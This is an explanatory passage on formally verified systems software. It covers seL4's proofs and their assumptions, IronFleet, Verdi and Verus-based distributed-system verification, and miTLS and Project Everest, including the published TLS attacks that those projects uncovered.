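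Confidentiality was harder to prove because it compares two runs, and refinement preserves only some properties of that kind. For example, if the specification allows the scheduler to run any runnable thread next, a kernel that picked one according to a secret bit would still refine the specification, and another program could learn the bit by watching which thread ran. A specification must fix such choices before a noninterference proof about it can apply to the code. The team also had to make its model of user programs more precise. For functional correctness, the model could let a program change any user-accessible memory, but noninterference required an exact account of which memory the running program could reach, at every level of the proof.

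### An example: a send-only channel

Suppose a system has a sender that nobody trusts, perhaps because it handles data from the internet, and a receiver that holds something important. They share one channel:

```
   sender  ---- send ---->  channel  ---- receive ---->  receiver
     |                                                      |
 read, write                                            read, write
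     v                                                      v
 sender's memory                              receiver's private memory
```

The sender's capability for the channel lets it send data and nothing else. The sender cannot use it to attach capabilities to its messages, which would give the receiver new authority. There is no edge from the sender to the receiver's private memory.

Authority confinement and integrity then combine as follows:

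```
if    the graph covers all the authority that exists in state s,
      the sender is running, and the system moves from s to s'
then  everything that differs between s and s' is something
      the graph lets the sender change                          (integrity)
and   the graph covers all the authority that exists in s'      (confinement)
```

The graph does not allow the sender to change the receiver's private memory, so that memory is the same in s' as in s. The second conclusion ensures that the theorem can be applied again to the next step. By induction, the sender can run for any number of steps without altering that memory. The argument assumes nothing about the sender's code, so an attacker who takes complete control of the sender still cannot alter it.

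The sender can still affect the receiver through the channel. If the receiver is waiting, a message changes its registers and wakes it up. The receiver may then write to its own private memory, and may corrupt it by handling a malformed message badly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the receiver has authority to write to that memory. The receiver's code needs its own proof, or at least careful testing.

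Information can flow back to the sender even on a "send-only" channel. The kernel does not store messages on this kind of channel, so a sender that waits for delivery can tell when the receiver was ready. A confidentiality policy has to allow for that flow, or the designer has to use a different mechanism.

### What the proofs assume

The example also fails if the sender controls a device that can write to memory directly, such as many network cards. The sender could tell the device to overwrite the receiver's memory without involving the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* includes this among the following assumptions:

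- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm, which mainly enter and leave the kernel and control the hardware, are correct.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines put the kernel into a correct initial state.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as its manufacturer describes.
- **Caches and address translation.** The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations of memory addresses.
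- **Direct memory access.** Devices that can write to memory are absent or behave properly, which means that someone must verify their drivers.
- **The kernel's own view of memory.** The team proved the conditions under which the kernel's memory behaves normally, but the proof assistant did not force the list of conditions to be complete.
- **Hidden channels.** For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every way in which information can travel. The Foundation acknowledges that this is false for timing, and Sison (2026) describes continuing work to add protection against timing channels to the proofs.

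The proofs also rely on Isabelle/HOL and, for the binary, on the other tools. The thesis *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation* found that the proofs of all the major verified kernels rely on the TLB assumption, because with a realistic TLB model even reading from memory would change the machine's state.

Faults have turned up in the parts of the system that these assumptions cover. The Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code in the more than 15 years of testing and use since the team finished that proof in 2009. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in configurations that have proofs. This is the developers' own record, but it includes their failures and agrees with what independent testers found in CompCert.

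The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical defect in verified 32-bit Arm configurations that was present in every earlier version. A program could keep a capability to a page of memory after the page was unmapped, so that no address led to it. If the program then requested cache maintenance on the page, the kernel did not check the mapping, and the whole system crashed. The proof had not caught this because it rested on the assumption that cache maintenance was correct. Another defect could let one thread overwrite a processor register belonging to another when the kernel ran as a *hypervisor*, a kernel that hosts whole guest operating systems. The proof also rested on the assumption that switching between threads, which relies on assembly code, was correct.

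The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the problems. Focusing an audit on this code makes sense because attackers can also use the proofs' short list of assumptions to decide where to look.

### Processors and configurations covered in 2026

seL4 is a family of kernels built from shared source code, and each proof applies to particular build settings on a particular type of processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, from May 2026, with later announcements. A dash means the Foundation lists no completed proof.

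| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with floating-point arithmetic | Proved | – | – | – |
| 32-bit Arm as a hypervisor | Proved | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm as a hypervisor, with floating-point arithmetic | Proved | Proved | Proved | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved, with the fast path in progress | Proved | Proved | Proved |
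| 64-bit x86 | Proved, without the fast path | – | – | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Proved | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | In progress | – | – | – |

The Foundation's list omits the RISC-V entry for the binary, so that entry comes from *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. Only the first configuration in the table also has verified system initialisation. None of the configurations' proofs covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, so drivers for devices with direct memory access need separate verification even on machines with that hardware. There are no security theorems for seL4 on 64-bit x86 processors, which most laptops and servers use.

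The 64-bit Arm confidentiality proof is new in 2026 and comes from Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification. Barry (2026), who works there, explains that the proof had to cover virtual processors for guest operating systems and the state of the floating-point unit, neither of which the earlier security proofs had included. Their contents can remain in physical registers after the kernel switches to another thread, so one component's data might be visible to the next.

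Anyone checking a claim about a product built on seL4 can start from its build settings. The build produces a single file containing all the kernel's C code, and the proof takes this file as input. According to *Which code is verified?*, every function in that file either has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or never runs as part of the kernel.

The *mixed-criticality* version is for systems such as cars, where urgent and less important tasks share a processor. It changes how the kernel accounts for processor time and adds about 15% to the code, according to slides from the seL4 Foundation. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V in 2026 and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm. Work on these proofs uncovered some of the faults corrected in version 16.0.0. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the rest of the C verification for the third quarter of 2027.

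All the completed proofs are for a single processor core. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, explains that the proofs treat each run of kernel code, from entry to exit, as one uninterrupted step. With several cores, a program on one core can change memory while the kernel on another is reading it, and two cores can be inside the kernel at once. Methods for proving concurrent programs exist, but they work best on small, self-contained algorithms, and seL4 is neither small nor self-contained. Its proofs had also grown past a million lines, which is a strong reason to avoid rewriting them.

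seL4 has a multicore version that uses locks to keep the cores from interfering, but a proof of it would need full reasoning about concurrency from the start. Proofcraft's plan is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, with its own memory and data structures. Programs on different cores then communicate through shared memory and by sending interrupts. The copies never touch each other's data, so much of the existing proof should still apply. The team can first prove that the resources stay separate and bring in true concurrency later. Lewis reported the first stage, verifying the changed code as though it ran on one core, as complete in 2024. The roadmap schedules the project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

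### Other verified kernels

Other research groups have made different compromises. CertiKOS, from Yale University, is a multicore kernel that uses locks. Its developers designed it for concurrency from the start, dividing it into many thin layers and proving in Rocq that each one correctly implements the next.

Researchers at the University of Washington designed Hyperkernel so that they would not have to write proofs by hand. They redesigned the system calls so that none contains an unbounded loop, which let the solver Z3 check each call against its specification automatically. In return they accepted a more restricted interface and a kernel that runs on one core.

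SeKVM, from Columbia University, is a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Its developers moved the code that keeps virtual machines apart into a small core and verified that core in Rocq. Even if the rest of Linux is faulty or compromised, it cannot expose or alter a virtual machine's data, although it can still stop the virtual machine from running.

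## Proving a distributed system: IronFleet

CompCert and seL4 each run on one machine. Databases, cloud storage and many other services run on several machines, or *hosts*, that cooperate by sending each other messages. The hosts all run at once, and any of them can crash at any moment. The network can delay, lose, duplicate or reorder messages.

Testing works poorly on distributed systems because their behaviour depends on the order of events. If three hosts take ten steps each, the steps can interleave in more than five trillion ways, even on a perfect network. The faults that testing misses often appear only after an unlikely combination of failures. In *Verdi*, Wilcox, Woos and colleagues (2015) describe one such fault in their own code for keeping copies of data on several servers. After a complex series of failures, a server could delete entries that it had already committed. They thought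 regular testing was unlikely to produce such a series, and they found the fault because their proof had to consider every execution.

Proofs on paper have not been a reliable alternative. Chord, a protocol for finding data spread over many hosts, had a published correctness proof, but later analysis with a model checker showed that the protocol maintained none of its published invariants. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) cites this as a reason to have machines check the proofs, and to prove the running code as well as the protocol.

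IronFleet is a method for proving that distributed systems are correct. A team at Microsoft Research used it to build and verify two systems in about 3.7 person-years. The proofs cover both *safety* (nothing bad ever happens) and *liveness* (something good eventually happens). The team wrote the specifications, protocols, code and proofs in Dafny, so the protocol they implemented could not differ from the one they proved.

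### A lock passed among hosts

IronFleet's method has three layers, which a small example can illustrate. Several hosts share one lock, perhaps so that only one can write to a file at a time. Each time the lock passes from one host to another, a number called the *epoch* goes up by one.

The top layer is the specification, a *state machine* that defines the possible starting states and the permitted steps:

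```
state:     history, a list of hosts
start:     history contains one host
step:      add any host to the end of history
relation:  every locked(n) message comes from the nth host in history
```

The specification describes the whole service as a single object and leaves out how the hosts communicate. Its last line connects it to the real system and mentions only messages, because an outsider can observe nothing else.

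The middle layer is the protocol, which describes what each host may do:

```
grant:    if this host holds the lock at epoch e:
              send transfer(e + 1) to another host
              stop holding the lock
accept:   on receiving transfer(e):
              if this host does not hold the lock, and e > its own epoch:
                  hold the lock, set its own epoch to e, send locked(e)
```

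At this level, integers have no upper limit and each host's step is atomic. The network model keeps every message sent, so any of them can arrive late, repeatedly or never.

To prove that the protocol refines the specification, one maps each protocol state to a history. For the lock, the history can be the first holder followed by the senders of the `locked` messages, in order of epoch. An accept adds one host to the history, while a grant leaves it unchanged. The mapping works only if no two hosts send `locked` for the same epoch, and proving this requires an invariant.

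The invariant is that either exactly one host holds the lock, or no host does and exactly one live transfer message carries it. Old messages never disappear from the model, so a transfer counts as live if its epoch is higher than its recipient's. *Ironfleet toy lock refined*, a model of the same lock for the verification tool Ivy, lists the supporting facts needed for the proof. The most important are that a holder's epoch is higher than every other host's, and that no transfer has an epoch higher than the holder's.

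A grant preserves the invariant because the new transfer's epoch is higher than any epoch so far, so the new transfer is the only live one. An accept raises the recipient's epoch to the transfer's epoch, so the transfer is no longer live and further copies of it have no effect.

Now suppose that a careless programmer leaves out the test `e > its own epoch` on host B:

| Event | Who holds the lock afterwards |
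|---|---|
| The system starts | A, at epoch 1 |
| A sends `transfer(2)` to B, which accepts it and sends `locked(2)` | B, at epoch 2 |
| B sends `transfer(3)` to C, which accepts it and sends `locked(3)` | C, at epoch 3 |
| The network delivers a second copy of `transfer(2)`, and B accepts it again | B, at epoch 2, and C, at epoch 3 |
| B sends `transfer(3)` to A, which accepts it and sends `locked(3)` | A and C, both at epoch 3 |

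The invariant fails when B accepts the second copy. An outsider can't see the fault yet, because B only repeats a message it has already sent. After the last event, A and C have both sent `locked(3)`, and no history can have both of them in third place. A test would find this only if it duplicated that message and delayed the copy until the lock had moved on. A proof attempt would expose the fault whatever the order of events, because the accept step doesn't preserve the invariant. Hawblitzel and colleagues' simplified listing of the protocol also lacks the check that would prevent this, while the Rust version in Docs.rs' *tla-rs 0.1.0* includes it.

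Programs that use the correct lock still have to handle messages that arrive out of order. The specification allows a delayed `locked(2)` to arrive after `locked(3)`, because it restricts who sends a message but not when it arrives. A file server that relies on these messages therefore has to ignore any message whose epoch is older than the newest it has seen.

### From the protocol to running code

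The bottom layer is the single-threaded program that runs on each host. It uses 64-bit integers and has to turn each message into a size-limited packet of bytes. The team proved that each pass through the program's main loop matches exactly one protocol step, and that a host reading a packet recovers the data the sender put in. Together with the proof about the protocol, this shows that the running hosts refine the specification.

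Fixed-size integers can overflow, as in the binary search example. In the Rust version of the lock, a host whose epoch has reached 2⁶⁴ − 1 never passes the lock on. This is safe, but every other host then waits forever.

In a real system, the steps of different hosts also overlap, because each host receives packets, computes and sends packets while the others do the same. IronFleet deals with this by *reduction*, an argument that one can rearrange the real order of events, without changing what any host sends or receives, so that each host's step runs without interruption.

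Hosts affect each other only through messages. Two neighbouring events on different hosts can therefore swap places unless the first is the sending of a message and the second is the arrival of that message. It follows that a receive can always move later, past events on other hosts, and a send can always move earlier. If a step does all its receiving before any of its sending, its events can close up around the point between the two:

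```
real order:    A receives    B receives    A sends       B sends
rearranged:    A receives    A sends       B receives    B sends
```

If A instead sent B a question and waited for the answer within the same step, B's whole step would have to happen between A's send and A's receive. No rearrangement could then make A's step run without interruption.

Within each step, the code must therefore do all its receives before any sends. A step may also include at most one operation that depends on time, such as reading a clock or checking for a packet and finding none, because such an operation ties the step to a moment that other hosts share. That operation must come after all the receives and before any sends. Dafny checks that every step obeys these rules. In 2015, the argument that the rules make the rearrangement possible existed only on paper, so it is part of IronFleet's trusted base.

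That base also includes the specification, the short main loop, Dafny, Microsoft's .NET compiler and runtime, Windows and the hardware. The method assumes that nobody tampers with packets and that their source addresses are genuine, which may be reasonable inside a data centre but not on the open internet. The *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports that researchers later found bugs at the boundary between verified code and unverified libraries in both IronFleet and Verdi.

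### Proving that the system makes progress

A system in which no host ever passes on the lock still satisfies the specification above. Adding a liveness property would rule this out by requiring that, for every host and every moment, there is a later moment at which that host holds the lock.

Safety can be proved one step at a time, but liveness is a property of infinite sequences of states. IronFleet expresses it in Leslie Lamport's *temporal logic of actions* (TLA), where □P means that P is true now and forever, and ◇P means that P is true now or at some later time. The lock's liveness property is that □◇(host h holds the lock) for every host h.

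Dafny has no temporal logic, so the team defined one in it. A behaviour is a function that gives the state at each step. □ becomes "for every later step" and ◇ "for some later step". Solvers often time out on formulas that mix the two, so the team hid these definitions from the solver except where a proof needed them. They then proved 40 general rules of TLA, which later proofs could use without going back to the definitions.

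The rule they used most shows that one condition, C, leads to another, D:

```
if    (1) once C is true, it stays true until D is true
      (2) whenever the action happens while C is true, D is true afterwards
      (3) the action happens infinitely often
then  whenever C is true, D is eventually true
```

For the lock, C could be "A holds the lock", D could be "a live transfer to B exists", and the action could be a grant. The first two parts involve only pairs of neighbouring states, which solvers handle well. The third is a *fairness* property. To make it easy to prove, the team wrote every action so that a host can always perform it. For example, the grant becomes "if this host holds the lock, pass it to the next host; otherwise do nothing". The main loop performs each action in turn, so if the loop runs forever, every action happens infinitely often.

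A full liveness proof is a chain of such steps. For the lock, the next step would go from "a live transfer to B exists" to "B holds the lock", but it fails for the protocol above because a host sends each transfer only once. If the network loses one, nobody ever holds the lock again. Hosts would have to resend the transfer until they received an acknowledgement, and the proof would have to assume that the network eventually delivers a message sent infinitely often. Hosts would also have to pass the lock round in a fixed order, because otherwise A and B could exchange it for ever while C waited.

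The last step in the proof, from the protocol's liveness to the program's, is less rigorous. *Trillium* (2021), which presents a later verification method, describes this step as a pen-and-paper argument that works for a simple loop whose parts all finish, but not for more complicated programs.

### What IronRSL and IronKV guarantee

IronRSL copies an application onto several hosts so that it keeps working when some of them fail. Its 85-line specification requires *linearizability*, which means the replicated system must give the same outputs as one copy of the application handling requests one at a time. The hosts use Paxos, a protocol for agreeing on the order of requests. A decision needs a *quorum*, a group of hosts large enough that any two such groups overlap. The main invariant is that no two hosts ever decide on different requests for the same place in the order.

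IronRSL also guarantees that a client that keeps sending a request to all replicas eventually receives a reply. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no agreement protocol can guarantee progress under all conditions, so the theorem has to assume that some quorum behaves well:

- From some point on, its replicas run their main loops at a minimum frequency and never run out of memory.
- From some point on, messages among these replicas and the client arrive within a fixed time.
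- From some point on, packets do not arrive faster than the replicas can handle them.
- The replicas' clocks stay within a fixed error of the true time.
- No replica stops because it has reached a limit that prevents integer overflow.

The program does not need any of these limits as input. But the team did not prove that the code runs its loop fast enough or stays within its memory, so an operator has to establish both in some other way. IronRSL also lacks a verified way for a host to recover from disk after a crash wipes its memory.

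IronKV stores values under keys and spreads the keys over several hosts to handle more requests. Its 34-line specification describes an ordinary table with operations to read and write entries. When an administrator moves a range of keys to another host, the data travels in a message, so the main invariant resembles the lock's. Exactly one host or one message in transit is responsible for each key. IronKV's liveness theorem is narrower than IronRSL's. It guarantees that the reliable-delivery component eventually delivers every message given to it, provided that the network eventually delivers any packet sent infinitely often. It does not guarantee that every client gets an answer.

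### Verdi: proving the simple case first

IronFleet's developers had to account for an unreliable network from the start. In Verdi, which a University of Washington team built in Rocq at about the same time, programmers can instead first prove their system correct on a network that never loses or duplicates messages. They then apply a *verified system transformer*, a function that turns the system into one that tolerates more faults. Each transformer comes with a proof that corresponding guarantees still hold. The idea came from the proofs of CompCert's compiler passes.

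Verdi's example is also a lock, but one central server manages it and keeps a queue of waiting clients. If the network duplicates a client's "unlock" message and the client gets the lock back before the second copy arrives, the server wrongly treats that copy as a new release. A transformer fixes this by giving every message a sequence number and discarding those that have already arrived. The proof of mutual exclusion carries over to the transformed system, so the programmer does not have to repair the lock or find a new invariant.

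Another transformer uses Raft, an agreement protocol similar in purpose to Paxos, to keep a service running when machines crash. When the 2015 paper appeared, the transformer's proof of linearizability still assumed without proof that every server applies the same command at each position in the log. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (Wilcox, Anton and colleagues, 2016) announced the completed safety proof.

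Hawblitzel and colleagues acknowledged that Verdi offered a cleaner way to combine components, but its implementation of Raft lacked some verified features of IronRSL, such as discarding old log entries and handling requests in batches. Verdi also had no liveness proofs at the time, though its repository has since gained a model for reasoning about liveness and a lock server with a liveness proof.

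### Successors in Rust

IronFleet restricts how programmers write code. *Igloo* (2020) points out that Dafny compiled to sequential programs, so a host could not divide its work among several threads. Proofs about data that changes in place were also hard, so the IronFleet team first wrote and proved slow versions that never modified existing data, then replaced the parts that mattered most for speed.

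Verus (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by verifying programs in Rust. Rust's compiler already enforces rules about which part of a program owns a piece of memory and may change it. Verus uses these rules in its proofs, so the solver has much less to work out about whether two references point to the same data. *Simplifying End-to-End Verification of High-Performance Distributed Systems* (Parno and Kapritsos, 2024), by two of IronFleet's developers, reports that Verus handles concurrent code and gives results orders of magnitude faster. It also describes Kondo, a tool that makes invariants easier to find by sorting them into recurring kinds. The lock needs two of these kinds, invariants about messages and invariants about which host owns something.

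Verus' *case studies* include a memory allocator, page-table code for an operating system, and a data structure that many processor cores can share. They also include a log that stays consistent if the machine crashes, a kind of recovery that IronFleet left out. Another case study is a port of IronKV. According to its documentation, *verified ironkv*, the port verifies only the program on each host and does not repeat the original's proof that the protocol meets the high-level specification.

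*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used Verus to verify *controllers* for Kubernetes, which manages applications across large groups of machines. A controller repeatedly compares the cluster's current state with a description of the desired state and corrects any difference. Liveness is central to the specification because a controller that did nothing would satisfy many safety properties but be useless.

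They give an example of a controller that creates a network service, then a configuration, then the application. On each run, it checks whether the service exists, and creates the service and configuration only if it doesn't. If the controller crashes just after creating the service, it finds the service when it restarts and skips the configuration, so the cluster never reaches the desired state, however many times the controller runs. In 16 popular controllers, testing tools had already found 70 bugs that also kept the cluster from ever reaching the desired state.

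Anvil's specification rules them out with one formula, for every description d:

```
□( □ desired(d)  ⇒  ◇□ matches(d) )
```

If d stays the desired state forever, the cluster eventually matches d and continues to match it. The formula sets no deadline and guarantees nothing if the desired state never stops changing. But the controller has no information about future changes, so in practice it has to reach any desired state that lasts long enough.

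The proof allows any number of crashes and network faults but assumes that they eventually stop. A controller may send at most one outside request per step, which keeps each step atomic, as IronFleet's rule about receives and sends does. The team verified controllers for three widely used programs, ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and Fluent Bit. It found deep bugs in early versions of its own controllers and in the unverified ones it used as references.

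All these systems assume that every host runs the correct program. But *Shipwright* (2025) uses Dafny to prove liveness for systems in which some participants may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. It also avoids reasoning about infinite sequences. For each task, the programmer defines a non-negative measure of the work remaining and proves that every step either reduces the measure or achieves the goal. CompCert's proof uses a decreasing number in the same way.

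## Proving a cryptographic protocol and its code: miTLS and its successors

IronFleet's proofs assume that nobody tampers with packets, but people do on the open internet, where most web traffic relies on Transport Layer Security (TLS) for protection. TLS has two main parts. In the *handshake*, a client such as a browser and a server agree on algorithms and secret keys, and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. The *record layer* then uses those keys to encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange. The attacker controls the network, so they can read, change, drop and invent messages, and they may also run their own clients and servers.

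Functional correctness is too weak a goal for such a protocol. Encryption is naturally specified by requiring that decrypting a ciphertext with the right key gives back the message, but a function that returned every message unencrypted would satisfy this. The noninterference property proved for seL4 is too strong, because different messages produce different ciphertexts and an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Cryptographers therefore prove that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of learning or forging anything.

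### Measuring the attacker's advantage

To make this precise, they define a game. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing and Proving the TLS 1.3 Record Layer*, give this one for encrypting messages of a fixed length:

```
start:        choose b = 0 or b = 1 at random, and a secret key k

encrypt(p):   if b = 0:  return the real encryption of p under k
              if b = 1:  choose a random c, add (c, p) to a log, return c

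decrypt(c):   if b = 0:  return the real decryption of c under k
              if b = 1:  return the p logged with c, or reject c if there is none
```

The attacker is a program that can call both functions and must then guess b. When b is 1, encryption is ideal. The ciphertext is random, so it reveals nothing about the message, and nobody can forge a ciphertext because only logged ones decrypt. An attacker who could read or forge real ciphertexts could therefore tell the two cases apart.

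The attacker's *advantage* is |2 Pr[correct guess] − 1|, which is 0 if the attacker guesses at random and 1 if the attacker is always right. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities that the attacker answers "1" when b is 0 and when b is 1. The probability of a correct guess is then ½P₁ + ½(1 − P₀), so the advantage equals |P₁ − P₀|. In this form, the advantages from several steps of a proof can be added.

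A simpler approach, the *symbolic* model, treats encryption as unbreakable and covers only logical flaws. Tools can search such models automatically. *miTLS* (Bhargavan, Fournet and Kohlweiss, 2016) describes a 2008 implementation whose developers extracted a symbolic model from 4,000 lines of code. Checking one version of TLS with one *ciphersuite*, or combination of algorithms, took 3.5 hours and 4.5 GB of memory. The tool found no flaws, but the model left out features that attackers later exploited, and it could not represent weaknesses in the encryption itself.

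### Replacing real modules with ideal ones

miTLS, which Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues (2013) presented in *Implementing TLS with Verified Cryptographic Security*, proves security in the computational model, where attackers have limited computing power and some chance of success. It consists of about 5,000 lines in the programming language F#, divided into modules. Each module has an interface written in *refinement types*, which are types with logical conditions attached, such as "a ciphertext that decrypts to p". The type-checker F7 passes these conditions to a solver. It checks each module using only the interfaces of the others, so the whole program takes less than 20 minutes.

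The interfaces also hide the keys. Code outside the encryption module can pass a key to `encrypt` or `decrypt` but cannot read it, so it has no more access than the attacker in the game. The proof can therefore replace the real encryption module with the ideal one and bound how well the attacker could tell them apart. The type-checker then verifies the rest of the program against the ideal module's interface.

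The 2017 proof of the TLS 1.3 record layer applies the same method all the way down to the ciphers:

| Module, from the bottom up | What it does | Why it is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher (ChaCha20 or AES) | Turns a key and a number into unpredictable bytes | Cryptographic assumption |
| Authentication code (Poly1305 or GHASH) | Computes a short tag that exposes changes | Mathematical proof |
| Authenticated encryption | Encrypts and tags one message | Follows from the two modules above |
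| Stream encryption | Numbers the messages | Type-checking |
| Length hiding | Adds padding and marks the type of content | Type-checking |
| Record layer | Changes keys when the handshake supplies new ones | Type-checking |

With ChaCha20 and Poly1305, the argument for the lower modules goes as follows.

1. Replace ChaCha20 with a truly random function. Every message has a different number, so the function gives fresh random bytes each time. Some of them become the key for the tag, and the others are combined with the message by exclusive-or, which makes the ciphertext random too. Let ε₁ be the largest advantage that any attacker within the allowed computing time has in telling ChaCha20 from a random function. If an attacker could notice the replacement with a greater advantage, running that attacker together with the rest of the record layer would distinguish ChaCha20 better than ε₁ allows,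 which is a contradiction.
2. Replace the tag check with a search of the log. The attacker notices only if they forge a valid tag. Poly1305 turns a message into a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret point modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points, so each attempt succeeds with at most a tiny probability ε₂, however much computing power the attacker has. This holds only if different messages give different polynomials and the code does the arithmetic correctly, and the team proved both.

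An attacker who tries q forgeries has an advantage of at most ε₁ + qε₂ against the record layer, because the difference between the first and last games cannot exceed the sum of the differences between neighbouring games.

Once the modules are ideal, the rest is an ordinary proof of the invariant that the messages the receiver has accepted are a prefix of those in the sender's log. If the attacker swaps the second and third messages, for example, the receiver looks for the third ciphertext under number 2, finds no such entry and rejects the ciphertext. The theorem guarantees only a prefix because the attacker can still cut the connection.

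AES adds another term to the sum because it never gives the same output for two different inputs under one key, whereas a random function occasionally does. After q blocks of 16 bytes, this difference adds at most about q²/2¹²⁹ to an attacker's advantage. The bound is 2⁻⁴⁹ after 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes, but it quadruples whenever the amount of data doubles. Delignat-Lavaud's team used bounds of this kind to derive recommended limits on how much data to send before changing keys.

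The type-checker verifies the programs, but people worked out the probabilities on paper. The trusted base therefore includes that calculation, along with the cryptographic assumptions and the verification tools.

The theorem for miTLS as a whole applies when a miTLS client and a miTLS server connect using strong algorithms and the attacker knows neither side's long-term private key. The data then stays confidential, and what one side receives is a prefix of what the other sent.

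### The triple handshake attack

Bhargavan and colleagues suggest judging miTLS by what they could not prove, because those failures led them to discover attacks. The most surprising attack involved users who log in over TLS. If Alice uses the same certificate to log in to Bob's server and to a malicious server run by Eve, Eve can pose as Alice by forwarding her signed login message to Bob. The known defence was for Alice to also sign an identifier for her TLS connection, so that Bob would see that it did not match his own connection.

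The team added these defences to miTLS and tried to prove that they worked. The proof failed, and the reason turned out to be an attack using three handshakes:

1. Alice connects to Eve, and Eve connects to Bob. Eve relays the random values that each side contributes and re-encrypts Alice's secret for Bob. The two connections then have the same *master secret*, from which TLS derives the other keys, because its calculation does not involve the server's certificate.
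2. Alice reconnects to Eve by *resumption*, a short handshake that reuses the master secret and sends no certificates. Eve relays the messages to Bob unchanged, so the records of this handshake are identical on both connections.
3. Bob asks for a new handshake with a client certificate. Alice's signature covers an identifier taken from the previous handshake, which matches Bob's. Bob accepts it and may attribute to Alice whatever Eve sent earlier on that connection.

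The flaw had been in the protocol since SSL 3, a predecessor of TLS, so software that followed the standard perfectly could still be vulnerable. In *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues attacked popular applications by exploiting false beliefs about what TLS guarantees. Earlier proofs had missed the problem because they did not cover sequences of connections or the forwarding of logins. The remedy, the *extended master secret*, is calculated partly from a digest of the handshake, so connections with different certificates get different secrets.

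### State-machine attacks and FREAK

A TLS program must track which message may come next. The standard lists a correct sequence for each kind of handshake but leaves programmers to combine them. If one handshake consists of message A then B, and another of C then D, carelessly written code might accept "A or C" followed by "B or D". That code would also accept A followed by D, a protocol that nobody designed or analysed.

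The miTLS team had proved that its code accepted only valid sequences of handshake messages. In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) used miTLS to test other TLS libraries. They generated invalid sequences by skipping a required message, repeating one, or switching to another handshake partway through. A tool built on miTLS filled in realistic contents for each message.

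| Library | Invalid sequences that exposed a bug in the client | In the server |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | – |
| NSS (used in Firefox) | 9 of 83 | – |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |

Some of these bugs were harmless, but the team turned others into ten practical attacks. In the simplest, against Java clients, an attacker could send a bank's public certificate, skip the key exchange, and go straight to the server's final message. That message needs an authentication code based on the master secret. The client had never computed a master secret, so it used an empty one, and the attacker could do the same. The client then accepted unencrypted data as though it had come securely from the bank.

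FREAK exploited code left over from US export rules that once limited RSA keys in exported software to 512 bits. In an "export" handshake, the server sends an extra message containing a short, signed RSA key. Browsers had stopped offering this kind of handshake, but clients based on OpenSSL, SecureTransport or Mono still accepted the extra message during an ordinary RSA handshake and used the short key instead of the one in the certificate.

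An attacker between the two sides could therefore ask the server for an export handshake, using the client's random value, and pass the signed short key to the client. The client would encrypt its secret with that key, and the attacker could factor the key to recover the secret and impersonate the server. Factoring took hours, but many servers kept the same short key for days, so attackers could factor it in advance. In internet scans, more than 25% of secure web servers still supported export RSA. The vulnerable clients included Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome.

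A related attack, Logjam, made clients use weak 512-bit parameters for another method of key exchange, Diffie-Hellman. In TLS, servers signed export and ordinary Diffie-Hellman parameters in the same format, so the attack worked even on clients that handled the order of messages correctly.

After reporting the bugs, Beurdouche and colleagues wrote a replacement for the part of OpenSSL that controls the order of messages. They verified the replacement, about 500 lines of C, with the tool Frama-C, assuming that the rest of OpenSSL did not interfere with the new code's memory. OpenSSL's developers rewrote their own message-ordering code for the next major release, partly because of this work.

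A full security theorem for OpenSSL would be much harder. In *Proving the TLS Handshake Secure (as it is)*, Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues (2014) confirmed that every mainstream TLS implementation shared key material between algorithms, some of doubtful strength. A proof that covers only a strong ciphersuite may therefore not hold for a server that also supports a weak one.

### Project Everest and TLS 1.3

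Researchers could look for flaws in the next version, TLS 1.3, before anyone had to deploy it. Drafts up to the tenth let an attacker force both sides back to TLS 1.2, whose signatures cover less of the handshake. The miTLS researchers helped develop and verify a fix in which the server encodes the highest version it supports in a random value that it signs.

In 2016, members of the miTLS and IronFleet teams began Project Everest, a collaboration between Microsoft Research, the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. They planned verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections, from the ciphers up to HTTPS. They wrote most of it in Low\*, a C-like subset of F\*, and built a compiler, KaRaMeL, to turn verified Low\* into C that other projects could use.

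This project produced the verified TLS 1.3 record layer in 2017, and it worked with Chrome and Firefox. The team also verified a record layer for QUIC, a newer transport protocol that uses the TLS 1.3 handshake. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026), in *Project Everest*, acknowledge that they never finished verifying the handshake code and did not attempt HTTPS.

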